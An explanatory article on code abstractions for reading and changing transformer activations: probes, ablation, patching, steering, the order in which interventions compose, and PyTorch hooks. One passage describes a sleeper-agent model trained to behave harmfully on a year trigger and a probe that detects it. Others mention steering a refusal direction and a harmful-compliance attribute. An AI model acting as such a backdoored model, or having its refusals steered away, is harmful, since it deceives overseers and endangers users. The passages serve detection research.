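# Programming abstractions for composable interventions on model internals

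## Activations and the ways researchers read and change them

Programming abstractions for interventions on model internals are language constructs and library interfaces that let researchers read and change the values inside a neural network while it runs. A network computes its output from its input through a series of intermediate arrays of numbers, called activations. A site is a named place in the computation where code can access an activation, such as the output of layer 12. Code that inspects the activation without changing it performs a read, and code that replaces the activation performs an intervention.

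Most of this code comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks compute their outputs. Some of it now runs in commercial products. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) give the example of Google's Gemini, where small classifiers read activations to detect misuse.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Nearly all work on interventions concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Older models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Current models mostly apply position information inside the attention computation instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

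The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Neither block overwrites the vectors it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that a running sum, the residual stream, goes from the bottom of the network to the top. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as

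$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the initial token vectors and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Deleting one block's output removes one term from that sum and changes the input that later blocks use to compute their own terms.

Inside an attention block, several heads work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. It compares queries with keys to get a table of weights,

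$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right),$$

and uses the weights to mix the values. Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of a query or key vector, softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the mask $M$ rules out later positions. The MLP block treats each position separately. Information thus moves between positions only through attention, and only forwards: a change at position 5 can affect position 9 but never position 3.

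After the last layer the model normalises the stream and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token, as *VISIT* (2023) describes for GPT-2. In simplified Python the whole pass is short:

```python
def forward(tokens):
    h = embed(tokens)
    for layer in layers:
        h = h + layer.attn(layer.norm1(h))
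        h = h + layer.mlp(layer.norm2(h))
    return unembed(final_norm(h))
```

The two surveys leave the normalisation steps out of their equations, but a programmer has to account for them because the array that enters an attention block is a rescaled copy of the residual stream. Adding a vector to the copy changes the input to that block only, whereas adding the same vector to the stream also changes the input to every later block.

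Programs usually process several texts at once, which adds a batch axis to the front of every array. "Width" is the length of the vector at each position.

| Activation | Shape |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, or the output of an attention or MLP block | [batch, position, width] |
| Attention weights | [batch, head, position, position] |
| Values inside an MLP block | [batch, position, MLP width] |
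| Logits | [batch, position, vocabulary] |

### Generating text token by token

One forward pass over a prompt gives probabilities for the next token. To generate more text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. The mask prevents earlier positions from depending on later ones, so their key and value vectors stay the same when a token is added. The program stores these vectors for every layer in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

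Generation then falls into two phases, which *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) sets out. During prefill the model processes all prompt positions together and fills the cache. During decode it handles one new token at a time: it computes one new query, key and value per head in each layer, compares the query with all the cached keys, and appends the new key and value. *PrefillShare* (2026) gives the step as a function,

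$$(y, \Delta C) = F_\theta(x, C_{\text{past}}),$$

where $x$ is the current input, $C_{\text{past}}$ the existing cache, $y$ the next token, $\Delta C$ the new cache entries and $\theta$ the model's weights.

The cache is the part of this formula that matters most for interventions. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the output of layer 12 at prompt position 5. The layers above compute their keys and values for position 5 from the changed stream and store them, so every later token uses the changed entries even if the intervention code never runs again. If the program instead reuses a cache from an earlier, unmodified run of the same prompt, it never recomputes position 5, and the intervention has no effect there.

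The position axis also changes length between phases. The residual stream has one row per prompt token during prefill, but its shape during decode is [batch, 1, width], so code that selects row 5 has nothing to select. Code that selects the last row runs without an error in both phases, but it acts on the end of the prompt during prefill and on each new token during decode.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads an activation and predicts some property from it. The usual form is linear:

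$$\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b),$$

where training on labelled examples sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Probes serve to find out whether information is present at a site, and to detect it once the model is in use.

Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector for a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. They built the detector without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They recorded the residual stream at the last token for pairs of prompts in which the assistant answered yes or no to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Projecting new activations onto that direction separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC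 (the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one) above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two groups of activations being so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

High probe accuracy shows that a classifier can recover the information from an activation, but later layers may still ignore it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activation and observe the effect.

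### Ablation

Ablation removes information. The code overwrites an activation with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with a version that lacks one direction $w$:

$$h \leftarrow 0, \qquad h \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[h], \qquad h \leftarrow h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

When $w$ is a probe's direction, the last formula tests whether the model relied on the information the probe detects. If task performance drops, the model probably relied on that information. If performance holds, the model may still have used it, since there may be a second copy elsewhere.

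Zeros look like the neutral choice, but they can mislead. The lecture slides CS 221M's *interventions* demonstrate this with a tiny network that returns the larger of two numbers $x$ and $y$. Writing ReLU for the function that turns negative numbers into zero, the network computes

$$A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y), \quad B = \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x), \quad \text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(y-100A) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x-100B).$$

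For inputs 3 and 5, $A$ is 0 and $B$ is 2. The large negative term suppresses the 3, so the output is 5. Setting $B$ to zero removes that suppression, and the output becomes 8, which is neither input. In this network a zero at $B$ means that $y$ is not the larger number, so the ablation introduces false information instead of only removing the information that $y$ is larger. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider averages slightly more principled than zeros because zero has no special standing among the values an activation can take.

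### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from the same site in a run on a different input. In the small network, a run on 8 and 2 gives $A = 6$ and $B = 0$. Copying both values into the run on 3 and 5 makes the output 3, the smaller number. This is the expected result if $A$ and $B$ together encode only which input is larger.

For a set of components $S$, an input $x$ and a second input $\tilde{x}$, the measured effect is

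$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow h_S(\tilde{x})]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model and $M$ some score of its output, often the difference between two logits. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the procedure with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves, say, the MLP outputs. Then comes a run on the Colosseum prompt in which the code overwrites one of those outputs with the saved one, and the researcher checks how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer shows which of them handle the landmark. The second prompt fixes the question: with an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence in place of the Louvre, the same code would locate where the model represents the language.

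The result also depends on which run supplies the activations. Copying from a corrupted run into a clean one shows which activations are necessary for the model's behaviour, while copying from a clean run into a corrupted one shows which are sufficient to restore it. For example, if a component fires only when both of its inputs are correct, corrupting either input stops it from firing, but restoring only one of two corrupted inputs does not make it fire.

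*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes an experiment on a transformer that classifies sounds from their spectrograms. The researchers ran the model on the sound of rain and replaced the first block's MLP output with the one from a run on the sound of a vacuum cleaner. The vacuum-cleaner logit rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the prediction changed to vacuum cleaner. The same patch in the second or third block also changed the prediction.

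Such a sweep requires a separate forward pass for each site. Attribution patching, an approximation that Cirillo and colleagues also describe, estimates the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. A tool that supports attribution patching has to give access to the gradient at a site as well as the value.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen vector to an activation in order to push the model's behaviour in one direction:

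$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ for the strength. A common way to get $v$ is to average the activations over examples of the wanted behaviour and subtract the average over examples of the unwanted one. Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with prompts that models refuse and matched prompts that they answer. Adding or removing the resulting direction strongly changes how often a model refuses. Barez and colleagues caution that steering is brittle. A direction that works on one model or task may fail on another, and a successful push may act through pathways that have little to do with the model's normal mechanism.

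Some experiments combine a read with a write. In conditional steering, the code compares the activation at an early layer with a stored vector and adds the refusal direction at later layers only if the two are similar enough. Blum and colleagues make the comparison at layer 12 and add the direction at layers 15 to 23. The read determines whether the writes happen in the same forward pass, so it must come first.

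### Eager execution, tracing and compilation

How a programmer can insert such steps depends on how the framework runs the model. In eager execution, Python launches each operation in turn and gets its result before moving on. Alternatively, the framework can first record the program as a graph of operations and then run the graph. One way to record it, called tracing, is to execute the function on stand-in values. Compilation turns the graph into faster code.

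PyTorch, the library most interpretability researchers use, is eager by default. A PyTorch model can therefore branch on its data, and a programmer can inspect any variable with a print statement, as UW PLSE's *How does torch.compile work?* (2025) explains. Eager execution is slower because the framework receives one operation at a time, so it cannot merge neighbouring operations or plan memory across them. Since version 2, PyTorch has offered `torch.compile`, which records graphs from ordinary Python code and compiles them. It stores each graph with guards, which check that the assumptions made during recording still hold. Recording stops where the Python code branches on a computed value. PyTorch then runs the compiled part, the Python interpreter runs the branch, and a new graph starts after it. This interruption is called a graph break.

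JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, also executes operations one at a time by default, but its main features rely on tracing. The function `jax.jit` runs the Python code once, with stand-ins that have a shape and a number type but no values, and compiles the recorded operations. Later calls with inputs of the same shape and type skip the Python code. In an example from JAX's documentation page *Tracing*, a print statement inside the function prints the stand-in on the first call and nothing on the second. An `if` that depends on a traced value raises an error.

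Reading an activation by printing it or appending it to a Python list works on every eager run, but at most once in a compiled JAX function. The condition in conditional steering is an ordinary `if` in eager code. In compiled JAX, the researcher has to rewrite it as an array operation, for instance by multiplying the steering vector by 0 or 1.

### What an abstraction has to provide

In the short `forward` function, the residual stream is a local variable, `h`, that code outside the function cannot reach. A researcher who wants to steer layer 12 can add a line to the loop. This works for one experiment, but each new experiment needs another edit, and the model's source fills up with conditionals that people are afraid to remove. The work also has to be repeated for every new architecture. A language construct therefore has to insert the reads and writes without changing the model's code.

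A programming abstraction for interventions has to be able to express the experiment. Blum and colleagues surveyed 20 published methods and could describe each as a read, a write or a conditional write at chosen layers. They distinguished eight kinds of location inside a layer. This small vocabulary covers methods that run inside a single request, but activation patching also needs to carry a value from one run to another, and attribution patching needs gradients.

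Researchers also want to combine experiments, for example to steer at one layer while a probe reads at the next. The combination is correct only if each piece of code receives the activation its author intended, either before or after the other's change. The order in which the interventions are combined determines which version it receives.

Finally, the code has to run with acceptable overhead. An extra Python call at every layer hardly matters in a short experiment on one prompt, but it can't be ignored in a system that serves many users at once, because such systems merge the batch and position axes into one and replay prerecorded GPU work without returning to Python between operations.

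## Composition of interventions

An intervention is a function $f$ on the activation $h$ at a site in the model. The code replaces $h$ with $f(h)$, and the remaining layers continue with the new value. Researchers compose interventions by applying several in one run, or in several runs that pass values to each other.

If two interventions share a site, the programmer has to choose which one acts first. If they are at different sites in one forward pass, the order of the layers determines which acts first. In activation patching, the interventions belong to different passes, and the pass that supplies a value has to compute it before the other pass can use it.

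### Two interventions at one site

In a two-dimensional example, the activation is $h = (3, 4)$ and the direction is $d = (1, 0)$. One intervention ablates $d$ by setting the component of $h$ along it to zero. Another steers by adding $2d$.

| Order | Start | After one step | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate $d$, then add $2d$ | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Add $2d$, then ablate $d$ | (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (0, 4) |

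If the ablation runs first, a probe that measures the component along $d$ returns 3 before both steps, 0 between them and 2 after them. If the steering runs first, the probe returns 3, 5 and 0 at the same points. All of these values are plausible, so a misplaced probe produces no error.

Ablating $d$ and then adding $2d$ sets the component along $d$ to 2 regardless of its previous value, which is useful for fixing a feature at a known level. Adding $2d$ and then ablating $d$ gives the same result as ablating alone.

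General rules follow from writing the operations out. Two additions always commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, because $h + s + t = h + t + s$ (apart from rounding in the last digits). For the ablation of a unit direction $d$, write $P_d(h) = h - (d \cdot h)\,d$. Combining it with the addition of a vector $s$ gives

$$P_d(h) + s \quad \text{(ablate, then add)}, \qquad P_d(h) + s - (d \cdot s)\,d \quad \text{(add, then ablate)}.$$

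The results differ by $(d \cdot s)\,d$, so the two operations commute only if $s$ is orthogonal to $d$. Vectors taken from real models are rarely exactly orthogonal, and the difference grows with steering strength. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tried strengths of up to 80 on unit-length vectors in Qwen models. At a strength of 80, if the steering vector and $d$ have a cosine similarity of 0.05, the results of the two orders differ by 4 along $d$.

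Two directional ablations can also conflict. Ablating a unit direction $e$ and then $d$ yields

$$h - (e \cdot h)\,e - (d \cdot h)\,d + (d \cdot e)(e \cdot h)\,d,$$

and in the opposite order the last term becomes $(d \cdot e)(d \cdot h)\,e$. The two results agree for every $h$ only if $d$ and $e$ are orthogonal or parallel. With $e = (0.8, 0.6)$ and the same $h$ and $d$ as before, ablating $e$ first gives $(0, 1.12)$ and ablating $d$ first gives $(-1.92, 2.56)$. Only the direction ablated last is really gone: the second result has a component of $-1.92$ along $d$, although the code removed $d$ one step earlier. A researcher who wants to remove both has to remove the whole plane that they span in a single operation.

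The rule for additions assumes fixed vectors. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, let the strength of each vector depend on the activation itself, through a gate $\alpha_i(h) = w_i \cdot h + b_i$. If the code applies two such interventions one after the other, the second gate reads an activation that already contains the first vector, and the result is

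$$h + \alpha_1(h)\,d_1 + \alpha_2(h)\,d_2 + \alpha_1(h)\,(w_2 \cdot d_1)\,d_2.$$

The last term depends on the order. Gurgurov and colleagues avoid this dependence by computing all gates at a layer from the activation before any of that layer's writes, and then adding the sum of the writes. Suppose a fixed steering intervention adds $2d$ to $(3, 4)$, where $d = (1, 0)$, and a gated one adds the first number to the second. If both read the original activation, the result is $(5, 7)$. If the steering goes first and the gate reads its output, the result is $(5, 9)$. An interface therefore has to specify whether interventions are applied in sequence or simultaneously.

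How much the order of two interventions changes a model's behaviour has to be measured. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure called order sensitivity, which is the gap between the success scores that two interventions reach in one order and in the other. They used it for lasting changes to a model's weights, such as editing facts and compressing the model, but it would also work for changes to activations. Pruning (setting some weights to zero) destroyed a fine-tuning edit much faster when it came after the edit than when it came before. The best order varied by method, and one way of storing weights at lower precision worked better after the edit while another worked better before it.

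### Hard interventions, soft interventions and interventionals

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give a formal account of composition in *Causal Abstraction*. They describe a network as a causal model, a set of variables in which each variable $X$ has a mechanism $F_X$, a function that computes its value from the other variables. They distinguish three kinds of change, which the table lists from least to most general.

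| Kind | Change to the mechanism $F_X$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard intervention | A constant replaces it | Zero ablation, activation patching |
| Soft intervention | Another function replaces it | Running a simpler stand-in for an MLP block |
| Interventional | A rule turns the old mechanism into a new one | Steering, directional ablation |

The usual ablations of a whole component are hard interventions. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(x, a)$ for a run on input $x$ in which the component $\mathcal{A}$ has the value $a$ and the rest of the model is unchanged. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resample ablation (which takes the value from a randomly drawn input) differ only in the choice of $a$. Steering is an interventional because it replaces $F_X(v)$ with $F_X(v) + s$, which requires the value that the old mechanism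 would have produced.

Hard interventions commute if they target different variables, but if they target the same variable, the last one overrides the others. Geiger and colleagues call this second property left-annihilativity and write it as $x \circ y = y$. In their notation, $x \circ y$ means $x$ first and then $y$, whereas Kolbeinsson and colleagues follow the usual mathematical convention and put the earlier operation on the right. A programmer translating a formula into code has to check which convention it uses.

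The two laws give every list of hard interventions a normal form, obtained by deleting each entry that has a later entry for the same variable and sorting the rest by variable. For example, "set layer 12 to $a$, set layer 20 to $b$, set layer 12 to $c$" reduces to "set layer 12 to $c$, set layer 20 to $b$". Two lists have the same effect exactly when their normal forms are identical. Geiger and colleagues call a set of operations with this structure an intervention algebra, and prove that soft interventions on single variables generate one too. They also point out that variable assignments in programming languages have the same structure, since `x = 2` overrides an earlier `x = 1`.

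Steering is more like `x += 2`. Running it twice adds 4, so the second application does not replace the first. Geiger and colleagues prove the general point with an interventional that swaps 0 and 1, which restores the original model when applied twice. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) restates the algebra as a way to determine which of two assignments prevails, and notes that changes that depend on the old mechanism "require more care". A runtime may therefore discard an earlier overwrite of a site but must never discard an earlier addition, and accidentally registering the same steering function twice doubles its strength.

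Some interventionals do behave like assignments. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, each operation fixes one decimal digit of a number. It needs the old value, because the other digits survive, but operations on different digits commute and the last operation on a given digit wins. The equivalent for activations is to set the component along a unit direction to a chosen value $c$:

$$h \mapsto h - (d \cdot h)\,d + c\,d.$$

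These operations form an intervention algebra over a set of mutually orthogonal directions. Ablating $d$ and then adding $2d$ sets the component along $d$ to 2, which is the case $c = 2$. If an interface offers this as a single operation, users cannot ablate and add in the wrong order.

### Different sites in one forward pass

The forward pass reaches layer 12 before layer 20, regardless of the order in which the program lists the interventions. If each function uses only the value at its own site, the listing order has no effect. The function at layer 20 still receives an activation affected by the change at layer 12.

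Suppose that a layer adds the first number of the activation to the second, so that $(3, 4)$ becomes $(3, 7)$. Steering by $2d$ before this layer, with $d = (1, 0)$, gives $(5, 4)$, which the layer turns into $(5, 9)$. Ablating $d$ after the layer then leaves $(0, 9)$, whereas without the steering it would leave $(0, 7)$. The ablation removes the steering vector but not the copy of it that the layer added in another direction.

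Overwriting the whole activation after the layer would erase both. In a transformer, this requires overwriting the residual stream at every position. Overwriting only one MLP block's output leaves the earlier change in the other terms of the residual sum. If only one position is overwritten, later attention blocks can reintroduce the change from other positions.

Conditional steering adds a dependency between sites, because the write at layer 15 uses a value from layer 12. A condition that depended on a later layer would create a loop. Geiger and colleagues give a two-variable example of a loop in which no assignment of values satisfies both mechanisms. Let $X$ be 6 if $Y$ is true and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be true exactly when $X$ is at most 5. If $Y$ is true, then $X$ is 6, so $Y$ must be false. If $Y$ is false, then $X$ is 0, so $Y$ must be true.

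The order of layers also affects how researchers compute steering vectors. They often compute the vectors for all layers from unmodified runs, although steering at one layer changes the activations at the next. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes a method called Mean Activation Transport, which instead computes the vectors one layer at a time, using activations that already include the steering at earlier layers.

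### Why joint effects do not add up

The joint effect of two interventions can differ from the sum of their separate effects, even if the interventions commute. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a system that multiplies two copies of its input. With an input of 3, the output is 9. Adding 1 to one factor raises the output by 3, and adding 2 to the other raises it by 6. Doing both gives $4 \times 5 = 20$, a rise of 11, which is 2 more than the sum of the separate rises. In general, this extra term is the product of the two changes, $\delta_1 \delta_2$. Attention multiplies activations in this way, and nonlinear functions such as ReLU cause interactions between layers. Gradient-based estimates, including attribution patching, miss the product term because they treat the output as a linear function of the changes. One remedy is to apply the intervention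 with the largest estimated effect and then re-estimate the others on the changed model.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) measures the size of this discrepancy in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task where the model has to complete a time span with a year later than the starting year. Ablating the block MLP1 lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum of the separate effects. The two blocks partly do the same job, so each becomes more important when the other is missing. For MLP1 and MLP3, the joint effect was smaller than the sum, as happens when blocks form a chain and ablating the earlier one already removes part of the later one's input.

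*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that ablating a group of attention heads together can have a larger effect than the sum of ablating each one separately. It used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". Some heads copy the name into the output, and backup heads take over when those are absent. Ablating all eleven heads together reduced the model's preference for the right name by 1.30, while the reductions from ablating each head alone summed to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive. A researcher who tested heads one at a time and added the results would therefore underestimate this group's combined effect by about half, even with correct code.

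Steering vectors also interfere with each other. Kang and colleagues combined vectors for output language, compliance with harmful requests and conciseness in four models, adding each at the layer where it worked best alone. The language and compliance vectors were nearly orthogonal and combined well, whereas the language and conciseness vectors grew more similar in later layers and combined less reliably there. Three attributes are too few to establish that the angle between vectors determines how well they combine, and earlier studies of adding vectors had mixed results. But reordering additions at one site could not remove such interference, because they commute.

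Gurgurov and colleagues found that how interventions are prepared makes a large difference to how well they combine. They paired nine languages with fourteen behaviours in nine models and scored the outputs from 0 to 100. Vectors of constant strength scored 49.6 on average, gates trained separately scored 64.8, and gates trained together scored 82.5. A gate trained alone learns its strengths from activations that no other intervention has changed, so those strengths no longer fit when interventions at earlier layers change its input. Developing interventions separately is one of the main attractions of composable code, but it makes them work less well together, and the programming abstraction can't fix this.

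### Values carried between passes

Activation patching composes two runs by using a value from the source run as a hard intervention in the base run. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. Either run can contain other interventions, and the result depends on which run they are in.

Suppose the activation at the site is $(3, 4)$ in the base run and $(1, 6)$ in the source run, and the researcher also wants to steer the base run by $2d$. Patching and then steering gives $(3, 6)$. Steering first gives $(1, 6)$, because the patch overwrites the steering. If the steering code is accidentally active in the source run as well, the saved value is already $(3, 6)$, and steering after the patch gives $(5, 6)$, twice the intended push. All three results have the right shape and look plausible.

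Longer chains occur in path patching, which tests whether one component influences another along a particular route. With one sender and one receiver, it takes four runs:

1. Run the source input and save the sender's activation.
2. Run the base input and save the activations of the components that should stay frozen.
3. Run the base input again with the sender's activation from run 1 and the frozen activations from run 2, and save what the receiver computes.
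4. Run the base input with only the receiver's activation replaced by the one from run 3.

Geiger and colleagues call this a recursive interchange intervention, because the value inserted in run 4 comes from a run that also contained interventions. A tool has to keep the saved values separate and apply each set of interventions only to its own run.

Generation also consists of several passes, so a change meant for every new token has to run again in each decode pass.

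### What a correct abstraction must guarantee

The examples so far lead to four requirements. One is that the abstraction must define an order for interventions at the same site, and the user must be able to see and change that order. The order can come from a list, as in Blum and colleagues' work, or from the nesting of effect handlers. Alternatively, the abstraction can define a simultaneous update, where every function reads the original value. An order that depends on which library loaded first does not meet this requirement.

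A program must specify whether each read happens before or after each write at the same site. If an ablation and a steering vector both act on layer 12, "the output of layer 12" is ambiguous, since it could mean the original value of 3, the 0 after ablation, or the 2 after steering. The saved value must also stay fixed. If the program keeps only a reference to an array, a later intervention that modifies the array in place will change the saved value too.

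Unless the user asks otherwise, each run should start from the unmodified model, even if the previous run's interventions ended with an error. Stored state, such as the outcome of a condition, should not carry over either, because a decision left in memory from one prompt can trigger writes for the next.

Each intervention needs a scope, meaning the prompts, token positions and generation steps on which it acts. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) specifies that its vectors act during generation but not during prefill. This still leaves unclear whether the first new token is steered. If the prefill pass covers the whole prompt, it also produces the probabilities for that token, so steering that starts with the first decode pass does not affect it.

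### Three test tasks

Three small tasks put these requirements to the test. Each has a definite correct result.

**Task 1** combines a probe, an ablation and a steering vector at one site, the output of layer 12. The program ablates $d$ and then adds $2d$. The user must be able to place the probe before, between or after the two writes. With the numbers used above, the correct readings at these positions are 3, 0 and 2, and layer 13 must receive $(2, 4)$. Moving the probe should not alter the activation. Swapping the two writes should take one visible change in the code and give $(0, 4)$.

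**Task 2: a write that depends on a read.** The program uses the result of a comparison at layer 12 to decide whether to add a vector at layers 15 to 23 in the same forward pass. Blum and colleagues run this conditional steering in a serving system. As in their system, the program decides separately for every token. It fails the task if it makes one decision for a whole batch or reuses the decision from the previous pass. If another intervention changes layer 12, the user must also be able to choose whether the comparison uses the activation from before or after that change.

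**Task 3: steering one of two prompts during generation.** Two prompts of different lengths run in one batch, and the program steers only the first, at every step of generation. During prefill, it adds the vector at the first prompt's last real token, which affects the first new token. In every decode pass, it adds the vector at that prompt's newest token. The second prompt must produce the same output as in a batch without steering, apart from rounding. The software fills up the shorter prompt with padding tokens. If the first prompt is the shorter one and the padding is on the right, code that selects the last row steers a padding token during prefill. The first new token is then unsteered, while all the later ones look right.

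## Hooks attached to parts of a model

PyTorch programmers usually insert reads and writes with hooks, which are functions that PyTorch calls when a particular part of the model runs. A PyTorch model is a tree of modules. The whole model is a module, each layer is a module inside it, and the attention and MLP blocks are modules inside the layers. Every module computes its output in a `forward` method, and programmers can attach hooks to any module without editing that method.

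### How a forward hook runs

The documentation of PyTorch specifies the interface. The call `module.register_forward_hook(f)` stores the function `f` on the module. From then on, each call of the module goes through these steps:

1. PyTorch runs the module's `forward` method and obtains the output.
2. It calls `f(module, args, output)`, where `args` holds the positional inputs.
3. If `f` returns a value, this value replaces the output. If `f` returns `None`, the output stays as it was.
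4. Any further hook on the module receives the current output in the same way. The rest of the model continues with the result.

Registering a hook returns a handle, and calling `handle.remove()` detaches the hook. Until then, `f` runs in every forward pass, including each decode pass during generation.

Hooks on a module fire in the order they were registered. The option `prepend=True` puts a new hook ahead of all existing ones, so two hooks that use it fire in reverse order. PyTorch also has global hooks, which apply to all modules and fire before a module's own hooks.

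A pre-hook runs before `forward` and can replace its inputs, which a forward hook runs too late to change. Attribution patching can use a full backward hook, which runs when PyTorch computes gradients and receives the gradients with respect to the module's inputs and outputs.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) gives a complete example of a pre-hook. The example runs the prompt "The truth is the" through Llama-3.1-8B with a hook attached to the last matrix of the MLP block in layer 16. The hook sets three of the matrix's input values to 10 at the final position, which inverts the meaning of the completion, for instance to "lie" instead of "truth". Defining the function, registering it, running the model and removing the hook takes six lines of code.

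### The test tasks with hooks

Task 1 combines an ablation, a probe and a steering vector at layer 12. With hooks, it looks like this:

```python
def ablate(module, args, h): return h - (h @ d)[..., None] * d
def steer(module, args, h):  return h + 2 * d
def probe(module, args, h):  readings.append(h @ d)

layer, readings, handles = model.layers[12], [], []
handles.append(layer.register_forward_hook(ablate))
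handles.append(layer.register_forward_hook(probe))
handles.append(layer.register_forward_hook(steer))
model(tokens)
for handle in handles: handle.remove()
```

With the numbers from the task, the probe records 0 and layer 13 receives $(2, 4)$, as it should. Swapping the lines that register `ablate` and `steer` makes the probe record 5 and layer 13 receive $(0, 4)$. Moving the `probe` line to the top or the bottom gives the other two correct readings. This doesn't change the activation, because `probe` returns `None`. The probe stores `h @ d`, a new array, so a later hook that edits `h` in place cannot change the reading.

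Hooks pass task 1 when one programmer registers all of them in one place. If a monitoring library and a steering library both attach hooks to layer 12, the order in which the hooks run depends on which library registered first, and a programmer can't tell that from either library's code.

Task 2, the conditional steering, takes two functions that share a variable:

```python
decision = {}
def compare(module, args, h):
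    decision["on"] = (torch.cosine_similarity(h, c, dim=-1) > 0.5)[..., None]
def refuse(module, args, h):
    return h + decision["on"] * r
```

The programmer registers `compare` on layer 12 and `refuse` on each of layers 15 to 23. The stored array has one entry per prompt and position, so every token gets its own decision. `compare` overwrites the array in each pass. If another hook on layer 12 changes the activation, the order of the hooks determines whether `compare` uses the activation from before or after that change. The code passes the task, but PyTorch does not manage the dictionary, so the programmer must make sure old decisions don't carry over into another experiment.

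Task 3 steers only the first of two prompts during generation:

```python
def steer_first(module, args, h):
    h = h.clone()
    h[0, -1] += v
    return h
```

PyTorch passes the hook the array but no information about padding or the phase of generation. The function is correct only if the software pads the shorter prompt on the left and uses a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model recomputes the whole text for each new token, but the hook steers only the newest position. Tokens it steered earlier then go through the model again without steering, which changes the experiment.

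### Values that a hook cannot reach

Hooks can access a module's inputs and outputs, but not local variables inside its `forward` method. In a typical model, each layer's `forward` method contains the two lines from the simplified code shown earlier, which add first the attention block's output and then the MLP block's output to `h`. The residual stream between these lines is not the output of any module. A pre-hook on `norm2` can read it, but replacing it there changes only the MLP block's input, because the second line still adds to the old `h`. A programmer can add a vector to the stream at this point by adding it to the attention block's output. Overwriting the stream there takes two hooks, one to save the layer's input and another to return the desired value minus that input as the attention block's output.

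Hooks often can't reach attention weights either. In many implementations, the softmax is an ordinary function call inside the attention module, so a hook can't be attached to it. Fast implementations use a fused kernel, a single GPU program that performs several operations. It computes the attention weights in small blocks and never stores the full array. A researcher who wants to patch the weights has to switch to a slower implementation that computes them explicitly.

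Whether hooks run also depends on how the program calls the module. According to a comment in a copy of PyTorch's source code hosted on Gemfury, calling `module.forward(x)` instead of `module(x)` silently skips all registered hooks.

### TransformerLens

TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, solves the problem of local variables by placing extra modules in the model's code. As TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains, a `HookPoint` is a module that returns its input unchanged and has a name. The line that adds the attention block's output would become

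```python
h = self.hook_resid_mid(h + self.attn(self.norm1(h)))
```

The stream between the blocks is now the output of a module, so an ordinary PyTorch hook can replace it. The same technique gives access to attention scores and weights, as long as the code computes them as separate arrays.

Researchers address hook points by name. The method `run_with_cache` returns the model's output together with a dictionary of activations, and `run_with_hooks` attaches functions for a single forward pass. Task 1 becomes one call (the functions take the arguments `h` and `hook` here):

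```python
site = "blocks.12.hook_out"
model.run_with_hooks(tokens, fwd_hooks=[
    (site, ablate), (site, probe), (site, steer)])
```

The list shows the order of the three functions, and the call removes them afterwards. For activation patching, `run_with_cache` saves a value from the run on one prompt, and a hook returns that value during the run on the other prompt.

Until version 3, the library could offer this only for models that its developers had rewritten to fit `HookedTransformer`, its single transformer implementation. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. By the release of version 2.0, the library covered roughly two dozen model families, and support for new models lagged behind the field. Any difference between a rewritten model and its original code on HuggingFace, where most researchers download models,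 was a potential bug.

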